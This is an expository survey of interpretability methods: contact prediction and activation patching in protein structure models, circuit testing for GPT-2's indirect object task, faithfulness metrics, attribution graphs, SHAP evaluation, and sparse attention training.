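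A more serious objection is that a renamed protein is unlike any natural protein, so any model trained on natural proteins might fail on it. Batra and Keluskar accept that unfamiliarity matters. They measured it by how far renaming lowered the likelihood ESM-2 assigned to the sequence, and found a rank correlation of −0.70 between unfamiliarity and the share of contacts that survived. But they argue that unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. When names were assigned at random, unfamiliarity stopped rising after six amino acids had been changed, but the share of surviving contacts kept falling, from 0.354 to 0.015. When names were exchanged within groups, unfamiliarity kept rising while most of the contacts survived.

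The reply is only partly convincing. A sequence's likelihood may stop falling because the model already treats the sequence as random, and the model's other calculations could still get worse after that. The comparison with the Potts model is also uneven, because researchers fit the Potts model afresh to the renamed proteins, while ESM-2 relies on what it learned from the original names. The MSA Transformer makes the comparison fairer because it reads the whole renamed alignment, and it still lost most of its contacts. But it was also trained only on the original names, and Batra and Keluskar acknowledge that a model trained on renamed proteins might pass.

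The test rules out the possibility that these models calculate contacts from statistics alone, whatever the letters are. The models could still have learned coevolution in training and stored it for particular amino acids. Such storage would be expected if ESM-2 looks up pairs of familiar segments, since it can't recognise a segment whose letters have all changed. The two studies are therefore quite compatible, even though one describes the models as learning evolutionary statistics and the other as matching patterns of letters. The contacts alone could not have distinguished the two mechanisms, because both give accurate contacts on natural proteins.

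### Changing a predicted fold from inside the model

To find out whether a prediction depends on an internal map of pairs, researchers have turned to models that output a complete structure. ESMFold first runs ESM-2, then passes the result through a "folding trunk" of 48 blocks, and finally converts it to coordinates. The trunk keeps two records. The sequence representation has one vector for each residue, and the pairwise representation has a vector $z_{ij}$ for each pair. In every block, the sequence vectors update the pair vectors, and the pair vectors influence attention between residues by adding a term to the score:

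$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + w \cdot z_{ij}$$

where $w$ is a learned vector for each head.

Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, used activation patching to study ESMFold and two other predictors, OpenFold and Boltz-1. They copied the model's internal vectors for a protein with a hairpin (two strands side by side, joined by a tight turn) into its run on a protein with helices in the same region, or the other way round, and checked whether the output contained the donor's shape. Of about 10,000 experiments that replaced both representations in all 48 blocks, about 40 percent succeeded. Swapping in the donor's amino acids instead produced hairpins less often.

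Next, they replaced only one representation in one block at a time. The table gives the highest success rate, in percent, for any block in the first or last quarter of the trunk.

| Model | Sequence, early | Sequence, late | Pairs, early | Pairs, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESMFold | 36.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 15.1 |
| OpenFold | 33.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 29.6 |
| Boltz-1 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 25.6 | 27.5 |

In ESMFold and OpenFold, the sequence vectors determine the shape early and the pair vectors determine it later. Replacing the pair vectors too early has little lasting effect, because the sequence vectors soon overwrite them. Boltz-1 fits this two-stage description less well. It transfers information from sequence to pairs before its main trunk begins, and replacing the pair vectors works almost throughout the trunk.

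Lu and colleagues confirmed the route from sequence to pairs by interrupting it. They replaced ESMFold's sequence vectors in the first block and switched off the sequence-to-pair updates for 15 blocks at a time. Hardly any hairpins formed when the interruption began in the first eight blocks, but it had no effect when it began after block 12.

They also tested whether patching the pair vectors did more than disturb the protein. For segments far apart in the chain, they copied in pair vectors from proteins in which the corresponding segments touch. This produced the intended contact in 46 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model. Random changes of the same size did so in 6 to 9 percent, and they pulled the whole protein together. Vectors from proteins whose segments don't touch never produced the contact. This is good evidence that the output depends on what the pair vectors contain.

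The next experiments tested what the vectors represent. Opposite electric charges attract, which can help hold the two strands of a hairpin together. Lu and colleagues found a direction for charge by subtracting the average vector of negatively charged residues from that of positively charged ones. They added this direction to one helix and subtracted it from its neighbour, without changing the amino acids. Doing this in early blocks produced hairpins in 20 percent of cases in ESMFold and OpenFold and 8 percent in Boltz-1. Random directions of the same size had a median success rate of at most 0.2 percent. Steering both strands of an existing hairpin towards the same charge pushed them about 10 ångströms apart, and in small proteins the effect grew with the strength of the steering.

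These effects go the way physics predicts, so general damage is unlikely to explain them. The charge direction used for steering may still include properties that tend to accompany charge, as Lu and colleagues point out. Most steering attempts also failed to produce a hairpin, and the resulting structures were often physically poor. After charge steering in ESMFold, 28 percent of the structures had a broken chain, compared with none of the normal predictions.

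In late blocks, the pair vectors encode the distances between residues. A linear formula fitted to the vectors accounts for about 90 percent of the variation in these distances. Steering the vectors along the formula's direction to bring two helices together produced hairpins in 16 to 18 percent of cases. Steering them the opposite way moved the targeted residues apart by an average of 10.86 ångströms, compared with 0.20 ångströms when steering in a random direction.

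In ESMFold's late blocks, the term that the pair vectors add to the attention scores separates contacts from other pairs almost perfectly. But when Lu and colleagues switched off this term for 15 blocks at a time in the hairpin experiments, nearly as many hairpins formed as with it on, though other blocks may have compensated. The pair vectors also go directly to the part of the model that produces the coordinates, where multiplying them by a constant changes the size of the predicted protein. The prediction clearly depends on the pair vectors, but perhaps not much on the attention pattern they help to create, so an attention map that matches the true contacts may not show how the model makes its prediction.

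### Sparse features in folding models

SAEs can find such directions without researchers choosing a property such as charge in advance. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on the last layer of the version of ESM-2 that ESMFold uses. When ESMFold received only the SAE's reconstruction of that layer, its predictions for 17 test proteins differed from the experimental structures by 3.2 ångströms on average, compared with 2.9 for the original layer. They then steered a feature that tracks how strongly residues repel water, which increased the exposed surface of myoglobin's predicted structure by 31.5 percent. Steering the hidden layer still changed the predicted structure when ESMFold received the correct amino acids. But this was one feature in one protein, and they note that a simpler method might have had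 the same effect.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, trained SAEs at five of the 48 blocks in ESMFold's trunk. A language model named the features from the residues or pairs that activated them most, and gave 91 percent of the pair features geometric names, such as "long-range tertiary contact". To test whether the trunk adds information beyond ESM-2, they predicted contacts from ESM-2's final vectors, with and without the trunk's features. The features raised the score from 0.636 to 0.954, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did not improve predictions of whether a residue is buried inside the protein, which ESM-2's vectors already predicted fairly well. The gain for contacts is partly due to the choice of baseline, which used only ESM-2's vectors and left out its attention maps, where it represents many contacts.

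They also drew an attribution graph between features in different blocks and tested its edges by ablation. For each edge between two pair features, they removed the earlier feature and measured the change in the later one. A fair control is difficult because almost any change in the direction the later feature responds to will affect it. For their main control, they therefore made a change that matched the ablation in size and in alignment with that direction.

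Removing the real feature changed the later one 1.64 times as much as this control did, and had the larger effect in 88 percent of 1,129 cases. It also changed the predicted distances between residues 1.81 times as much. With a weaker control, matched only for size, the effect on the later feature was 31.7 times as large. Most of that ratio came from the direction of the change, which a random control almost never shares. The smaller ratio of 1.64 is better evidence that the specific features matter, but it is an average over many edges, and removing any single feature left the predicted structure largely unchanged.

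Liu and colleagues also compared the edges with known biochemistry and found that about 73 percent agreed with it. One that didn't runs from a feature for contacts within a helix to a feature for the amino acid valine, which tends to disrupt helices. They count such edges as unsupported because they are biochemically implausible, but ESMFold may still link the two features, perhaps because it has learned that valine is less likely there, or because it has learned something wrong. An edge that makes biochemical sense could also have no effect on the prediction. Only the ablations test whether an edge affects the prediction, and Liu and colleagues report those results for all the tested edges together, not separately for supported and unsupported edges.

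## How is a proposed circuit tested, and do the tests agree?

Liu and colleagues removed features from ESMFold one at a time, which shows whether each feature matters. Calling a small set of components a circuit is a stronger claim, because it means they carry out a task together. Researchers test this by ablating everything outside the set and checking whether the model can still do the task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this for the "Alice and Bob" task in GPT-2 small, and their circuit has since become the standard test case.

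### Clean and corrupted prompts

The task is formally called indirect object identification. A clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The corrupted version uses the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". No name repeats, so nothing in the sentence makes one name the right answer.

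Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 small's average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3 percent of prompts. Other set-ups give lower figures, such as the 79.7 percent accuracy reported in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

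### Tracing the circuit backwards

Patching in a head's output from the corrupted run can affect every later component. To find out which later components a head influences directly, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching. It measures the effect of a sending head on a chosen receiver, which can be another head's query, key or value, or the final residual stream:

1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and save all the activations.
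2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output set to its corrupted value. Hold every other head at its clean value, but let the MLP layers recalculate.
3. Record the value that the receiver would have had in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded value, let everything after it run normally, and measure the change in the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues started from the output and found three heads that strongly favoured the right name. These "name movers" attend to "Mary" from the last position and copy it. They checked the copying separately by calculating what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

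Next they looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found four "S-inhibition heads" ("S" for the subject, John), which read from the second "John" and make the name movers attend less to the first "John". Heads in earlier layers detect that "John" has already appeared. The full circuit has 26 heads.

Testing every connection like this is slow. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components, and each one needs its own intervention. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, using one run on each prompt and one backward pass to compute gradients:

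$$\text{effect} \approx (z' - z)^\top \nabla L$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the sender's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the receiver's input. The loss $L$ can be the negative logit difference.

The estimate fails if the loss is flat near the clean value but changes further away. Suppose the loss is $\max(0, 1-z)$, with a clean value of 3 and a corrupted value of 0. Patching raises the loss from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (*Have Faith in Faithfulness*, 2024) instead averaged the gradient over five blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. If the blends put $z$ at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, the gradient is −1 at 0.6 and zero at the rest. The average is −0.2, which gives an estimate of −3 × −0.2 = 0.6. This is still below the true effect of 1, but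 much closer than zero.

### Running the circuit by itself

To test the finished circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over corrupted prompts. They proposed three criteria. $F(M)$ is the average logit difference of the full model, and $F(C)$ is that of the circuit.

Faithfulness, in this narrower sense, requires $F(C)$ to be close to $F(M)$. The circuit's logit difference was 3.10, or 87 percent of the model's. However, all the MLP layers were still running in this test, and ablating every MLP layer after the first made the model unable to do the task. The result therefore shows that these heads are nearly sufficient when combined with the MLP layers.

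Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same heads. For any set $K$ of heads in the circuit, this gap should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Removing random sets of heads, or all the heads of one type, produced only a small gap. But the circuit failed the hardest version of this test, in which a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole logit difference.

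Minimality requires every head in the circuit to be needed. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that removing both $v$ and $K$ gives a clearly different result from removing $K$ alone. Every head passed, although some changed the logit difference by only about 1 percent of its original value.

These criteria can disagree. A circuit with fewer heads did at least as well on faithfulness, but removing random sets of heads, or all the heads of a given type, easily showed that it was incomplete.

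### Self-repair

The heads missing from the simpler circuit included eight that Wang and colleagues had found by accident. When they ablated all three name movers, they expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Other heads had taken over, an effect researchers call self-repair. Four of the eight "backup" heads already behaved much like name movers in normal runs. The other four did different things, such as copying both names equally. One head that normally worked against the right answer began to favour it after the ablation.

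Self-repair makes components look less important than they are. Suppose a head adds 3.0 to the logit difference, but other heads add 2.8 more when it is removed. Ablating the head then lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, so someone ranking heads by ablation might leave it out of the circuit. Path patching from that head to the output would give 3.0, because it holds the other heads at their clean values. Both numbers are correct, since path patching measures what the head contributed in that run and ablation measures how much the output depended on having it.

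Running the circuit by itself doesn't reveal this problem. If the backup heads are outside the circuit, the experimenter ablates them, but the main heads can still do the task. The missing backups matter only when the experimenter removes the main heads from both the circuit and the full model, as in the completeness test.

Wang and colleagues suggest that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they didn't test this.

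### How the ablation changes the score

Researchers now usually score a circuit by how much of the model's performance it recovers compared with a model in which everything is ablated:

$$\text{score} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference or another measure of performance, and $\emptyset$ is the fully ablated model. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means it matches the full model. The table shows the scores of one imaginary circuit under two kinds of ablation.

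| Ablation | Circuit | Fully ablated | Full model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average values | 3.3 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80 |
| Values from another prompt | 2.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 / 5.0 = 0.60 |

The circuit contains the same heads in both rows. Only the values that replace everything else have changed.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much the choice of ablation method affects the measured faithfulness of Wang and colleagues' circuit. They divided the circuit's logit difference by the model's, as in the original 87 percent result. This percentage generally fell when they used values from single corrupted prompts instead of averages, or ablated heads at every token position instead of only where the circuit didn't need them. It rose when they ablated connections instead of whole heads. The version that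 best matched the original hypothesis, which specified connections at particular token positions, gave a median well over 100 percent.

The score even depends on whether averaging across prompts comes before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so averaging first gives a recovery of 100 percent. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. In the real data, Miller and colleagues found some prompts with values in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit's average was close to the model's partly because very high and very low values cancelled out.

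Some researchers conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its correct circuit is known. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information and breaks the program, but replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit therefore depends on whether keeping track of positions counts as part of the task. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on compiled models like this one, but all three recovered the correct circuit perfectly when the researchers used the same kind of ablation to find the circuit and to define the correct answer.

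This explains much of the variation, but scores far from 1 are still a problem. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits with scores of 0.07 and 3.48. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that work against the answer, because it then does the task better than the model it is meant to describe.

A new circuit's similarity to an accepted one does not show that it reproduces the model's behaviour, so the circuit must also be run. Earlier work had found that circuits produced by edge attribution patching shared many components with circuits found by hand. But when Hanna and colleagues tested circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small, the method's circuits for subject-verb agreement recovered none of the model's performance until they contained 1,000 connections, partly because they left out an essential connection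 from the input to the first MLP layer.

Circuits can also be tested by swapping them between tasks. In one such test, the circuit for naming a word's category and the circuit for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. The overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the difference in scores.

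### What the benchmarks found

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid an arbitrary choice of circuit size in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, by scoring circuits that contain anywhere from 0.1 percent of a model's connections to all of them. Their "performance ratio" is the area under the curve of scores across these sizes, so it rewards circuits that do the task well. Their "distance" is the area between that curve and 1, the score for matching the model, so it penalises a circuit for doing either worse or better than the model.

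They also trained a model to do the indirect object task using a known circuit, and scored each method on how well it ranked the true connections above the others. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Distance, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Distance, Qwen 2.5 (lower is better) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
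| Gradient estimate, corrupted values | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Gradient estimate, average values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Gradients averaged over blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

The tests disagree. Exact patching, which the gradient methods try to approximate, was best on GPT-2 but did badly on the other two tests. Mueller and colleagues may have used too few examples, because the method is slow. Exact patching also measures each connection separately, so it can miss connections that back each other up. Information Flow Routes, which involves no intervention, did poorly on distance but matched the blended-input method at finding the known circuit.

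Using average values gave a much worse distance on GPT-2 than using corrupted values, but a slightly better ranking of the true connections. Mueller and colleagues measured distance by inserting corrupted values, which favours methods that choose connections in the same way. The known circuit comes from only one specially trained model, so it isn't enough to show which method is best, but it does show that a method can do well on distance without being the best at finding the connections a model uses.

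*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports how eight newer methods did on the same benchmark. Some connections seemed to help the task in one sample of prompts and harm it in another. A more careful selection method that included dropping these unstable connections gave some of the lowest distances. Combining several methods gave the highest performance ratios, including 2.43 on GPT-2. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score 1, so this result is better evidence that the combined methods find helpful components than that they describe the model.

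On GPT-2's indirect object task, every newer method that Arad and colleagues list had a distance of 0.02 or 0.03, so the task no longer separates good methods from bad ones. A method that traces whole paths through the model scored 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen 2.5. The GPT-2 circuit is also now too well known to be a good test of AI agents that look for circuits, because an agent could be remembering it rather than discovering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main types of head, though it credits the work to Anthropic rather than Redwood Research.

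### What the circuit's heads communicate

A circuit can contain the right heads while researchers misunderstand what the heads do. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads pass on two kinds of information about the repeated name, namely which name it is and where it first appeared. They patched in outputs from prompts where one or both were different, and found that the logit difference was roughly

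$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the opposite one, and $t$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. When both were reversed, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. Position therefore mattered more than the name itself.

The researchers expected the position information to be mostly the distance between the two mentions of "John". Patching in outputs from prompts with extra text at the beginning had no effect, which fits this. But swapping "Mary" and "John" in the first clause changes both the distance and the side of "and" on which "John" appears, so the experiment couldn't show which of the two mattered.

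Kissane and colleagues separated them with their SAEs. Hundreds of features were active at the second "John" across 100 prompts, but only three lowered the logit difference by more than 0.2 on average when ablated one at a time. Two respond to a repeated name that first came before "and", and one to a repeated name that first came after it. All three come mainly from the same induction head, whose attention map looks like ordinary induction in both cases. The patching tests described earlier confirmed this reading without relying on the SAE, since replacing "and" did far more damage than changing the names and distances.

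The name "S-inhibition head" is also only partly right. These heads make the name movers attend less to "John" if it comes after "and", as Wang and colleagues described, but attend more to "Mary" if "John" comes before "and". Kissane and colleagues found this by QK attribution, in which eight pairs of features accounted for 62 percent of the variation in the relevant attention scores. They couldn't redo the whole circuit this way, because SAE reconstructions damaged the model's performance when they replaced the outputs of several layers, including those that contain the S-inhibition heads.

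The original circuit scored 87 percent even though its discoverers had probably misidentified its most important signal. The score tests whether the chosen heads are enough to reproduce the behaviour, but not whether the signals they pass to one another have been described correctly.

### Checking an attribution graph

An attribution graph needs a further check because it describes a replacement model, in which transcoder features replace the MLP layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, the best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so very easy cases didn't inflate the figure.

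To study a single prompt, researchers add the replacement model's errors back in as constants and freeze the attention weights and normalisation. The replacement model's outputs then match the original model's exactly, but only because the added errors make up the difference, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

The size of the error terms is more informative. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", 61 percent of the influence on the answer could be traced back through features to the input when the graph used a cross-layer transcoder. The rest started at error terms, which the graph doesn't explain. With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, the figure was 37 percent. The two versions differ much less on a more lenient score, which gives partial credit when features explain some of a node's inputs.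 The cross-layer version scored 80 percent and the ordinary one 78 percent.

The most direct check is to change a feature in the original model and compare the results with the graph's predictions. Across 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature in each graph and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.72. This is encouraging, but only the indirect effects are a real test, because with attention frozen, simple arithmetic almost guarantees that a feature will have the predicted direct effect on another.

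A broader test made the same change in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. They differed considerably more in later layers, especially in size. The researchers often had to push features well below zero, instead of just switching them off, to affect the output noticeably. The graphs are thus a fairly good guide to which features matter, but a poor guide to how much the output will change, and the agreement condition of Madsen and colleagues requires them to predict the amount of change.

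### SHAP scores for features

Scoring features with a standard attribution formula takes much less computation than intervening on each one. SHAP, a popular formula based on an idea from game theory, credits each feature with the change in a prediction when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether SHAP scores predict the effects of changing SAE features in GPT-2 small.

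One study trained small classifiers to judge film reviews from GPT-2's SAE features, then scored the features with SHAP and two gradient-based methods. It also steered each of 116 features and measured how much this changed GPT-2's tendency to predict "wonderful" over "awful". For the nonlinear classifier, the three methods agreed fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and they did not reliably predict whether a feature would raise or lower the likelihood of "wonderful". Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is faithful.

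The comparison is not an entirely fair test of SHAP, because the SHAP scores explain the classifier while the interventions measure effects on GPT-2. The classifier can rely on a feature that GPT-2 uses little when predicting "wonderful" or "awful". The low correlations show that a classifier's important features are a risky guide to the language model's, but not that SHAP explains the classifier badly.

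Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked the changed features well above the others, scoring 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, SHAP scored 0.52, although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77 percent of cases. They suggest that deleting a word changes many features slightly, so no single one stands out.

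## Does training a model to attend sparsely give a truer picture of it?

The circuit methods described so far search a trained model for a small part that can do a task. Some researchers instead change the training so that the model has fewer connections to explain. The resulting circuit maps are much easier to read. Whether they are more faithful depends partly on which model they are supposed to describe, because removing connections during training also changes how the model works.

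### An early doubt

An ordinary softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero. An alternative called sparsemax can, because it chooses the weights $p$ that lie closest to the scores $s$:

$$\text{sparsemax}(s) = \arg\min_p \|p - s\|^2$$

Attention weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. For scores of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5, softmax gives weights of 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12, while sparsemax gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Many researchers assumed that sparse attention maps are more interpretable because they give weight to only a few items.

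Meister, Lazov and colleagues tested this assumption in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021), using BiLSTMs and transformers on three of the text datasets that Jain and Wallace had used. They first measured how evenly the words influence each hidden vector, from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (every word has the same influence). For the BiLSTM on IMDB reviews, the average was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. In the other settings, sparsemax lowered the score by at most 0.10. So even when an attention map picks out only three hidden vectors, many words may have affected the prediction through them.

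Meister and colleagues then varied the degree of sparsity. On IMDB, attention agreed less with gradient and leave-one-out scores for the words as it became sparser. They suspect that the model responds to sparse attention by spreading information differently over its hidden vectors. They mention one earlier study that reached a more favourable conclusion with a different measure.

Another of their results is hard to interpret. They report a correlation of −0.935 between the sparsity setting and how widely importance is spread over the words, and conclude that sparser attention spreads importance more widely. But by their own definition a higher setting means sparser attention, so a negative correlation should mean the opposite. The evidence that sparsity makes attention a worse explanation is therefore weaker than the evidence that it doesn't help much.

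### A gate on every edge

A BiLSTM mixes words before its attention layer reads them, so making that one layer sparse can't stop the mixing. In a transformer, tokens mix only through attention, and closing most of the edges in every layer would stop most of it. Draye, Lei and colleagues did this in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They took trained language models, gave every attention edge an on-off gate, and continued training as follows:

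1. The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ set the probability that the gate between them is open. The model then draws each gate at random:

$$G_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big)$$

2. The gate multiplies the ordinary attention weight, so a closed gate ($G_{ij} = 0$) blocks the value completely:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j G_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, v_j$$

3. Training penalises the expected number of open gates in each layer, which is the sum of their probabilities:

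$$\mathbb{E}|G| = \sum_{i,j} \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

4. A constraint keeps the prediction loss $\mathcal{L}$ at or below a target $\tau$, set close to the original model's loss:

$$\min_\theta \sum_\ell \mathbb{E}|G^{(\ell)}| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L} \le \tau$$

The method minimises the number of open gates plus $\lambda(\mathcal{L} - \tau)$, adjusting $\lambda$ during training. When the loss is above the target $\tau$, $\lambda$ grows and puts more weight on prediction; when the loss is below it, $\lambda$ shrinks and more gates close. The method uses a smooth approximation to the random draw so that it can compute gradients, and an extra term in the loss keeps the new model's predictions close to the original's.

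The gated weights no longer have to add up to 1. If a position's attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and only the first gate is open, the head passes on only 0.6 times the first value. If all three gates are closed, the head adds nothing. This removes one reason for attention sinks, since a head no longer has to put its attention somewhere when no position is relevant. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the opening marker fell to almost zero from the sixth layer onwards, while in the original it stayed high.

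The table shows some of the results. The sparse models' losses are the targets, which training met to within 0.01.

| Measure | Original | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| Loss, OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 |
| Open attention edges, GPT-2 | all | 0.22% |
| Open attention edges, OLMo-7B | all | 0.44% |
| Heads needed for 90% of GPT-2's performance at copying a string of letters | 61 | 9 |

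The sparse models predict text slightly worse than the originals. On average, they give the correct next token a probability about 2 percent lower for GPT-2 and 4 percent lower for OLMo. In a 64-token text, a GPT-2 head has fewer than ten open edges on average, so most positions receive nothing through it. The nine heads in the copying circuit also have cleaner attention maps, in which each token attends to one earlier token at a fixed distance.

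On several other tasks, including versions of the "Alice and Bob" task, circuits that explained 90 percent of the model's preference for the right answer had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges. Some of the reduction in edges was inevitable, because a circuit can't include a closed edge and the sparse GPT-2 has about 450 times fewer open edges than the original. The smaller number of heads is more informative, although some heads in the sparse model are almost entirely inactive.

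Draye and colleagues also built attribution graphs for both versions of GPT-2. In the sparse model, they needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions within heads and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90 percent of a typical edge between two features. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried most of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Computing a graph's head contributions took minutes instead of hours. QK attribution is much more practical in the sparse model because a researcher has only a handful of attention scores to explain.

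However, these graphs depend on cross-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known mechanism, that such transcoders can represent a multi-step computation as a sum of single steps. The five heads that seem to act in parallel might therefore be part of a longer chain that the graph doesn't show. The copying circuit doesn't have this problem, because it comes from patching the model itself.

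### What a closed gate rules out

In an ordinary attention map, a weight of 0.01 might matter if the value it multiplies is large. A closed gate removes this doubt because the head copies nothing along that edge. We can also reasonably expect the sparse model to keep working when experiments close more gates, at least those that were sometimes closed in training. This would bring it closer to meeting the validity condition of Madsen and colleagues.

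A position behind a closed gate can still affect the result, though, because its score remains in the softmax. GPT-2 divides each product of query and key by 8 before the softmax, but the gates use the undivided product. Suppose the product is 4 for one position and −8 for forty others. The first gate is open 98 percent of the time, and each of the others is closed 99.97 percent of the time. In the softmax, the first position contributes $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ and the others contribute $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ each, or 14.7 altogether. The first position's weight is therefore only 0.10, although it is probably the only one with an open gate. Without the other forty, its weight would be 1. The map shows exactly which values a head copies, but it omits some of what determines how strongly the head copies them.

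A token can also influence another indirectly, through open gates in different layers. Lei had dealt with this problem in earlier work, from which Draye and colleagues took their gates. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, trained a transformer as a "world model", which predicts what the objects in a scene will do next. To find every possible route between objects, they add the identity matrix $I$ to each layer's table of gates and multiply:

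$$\bar{G} = (G^{(L)} + I) \cdots (G^{(2)} + I)(G^{(1)} + I)$$

The entry $\bar{G}_{ij}$ is the number of open routes from object $j$ to object $i$. If B reads from A in the first layer and C reads from B in the second, neither layer has an edge from A to C, but $\bar{G}$ counts one route. The formula resembles attention rollout, but a zero in $\bar{G}$ means no value from $j$ can reach $i$. SPARTAN penalises the number of routes, whereas sparse post-training penalises the edges in each layer separately.

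Some of the test scenes were simulated, so Lei and colleagues could compare the model's routes with the true causes by counting the edges that were wrongly present or missing. In a version of the video game Pong, SPARTAN averaged 1.51 errors and an ordinary transformer 6.37. In a physics simulation with balls, walls and cannons, the figures were 1.17 and 6.29. The ordinary transformer did worse even though the researchers used the correct answers to choose the best cut-off for its attention weights. Both models predicted the scenes about equally well. On real traffic, SPARTAN also came closer to causes labelled by people (6.84 errors against 10.6), though Lei and colleagues treat those labels as subjective.

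This is good evidence that sparse training can make a map match the outside world better. It also seems to make the model depend on the right objects, since removing objects that had no effect on the outcome changed SPARTAN's predictions much less than the ordinary transformer's. However, *SPARTAN* does not prove under what conditions the sparsest accurate graph is the true one. If two objects always move together, a model can predict well by reading from either, and the penalty does not favour the real cause.

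The method also receives a scene already divided into objects. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) has since applied the same gates to the similar problem of working out which hidden parameters affect which parts of a physical system. A language model has no comparable list of true causes, so the success in Pong only indirectly supports sparse maps of text.

### Which model does the map describe?

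Sparse post-training adds gates to a model and also changes its weights, over 1.2 million steps in the case of GPT-2. The resulting model predicts text almost as well as the original with very few attention edges, but this does not show that the original made little use of its other edges. Draye and colleagues suggest that much of the attention computation is redundant, but they also say that keeping only each position's strongest edges in a trained model, without further training, ruins its performance. The original model therefore depends on at least some of its weaker edges, and further training teaches it to manage without them.

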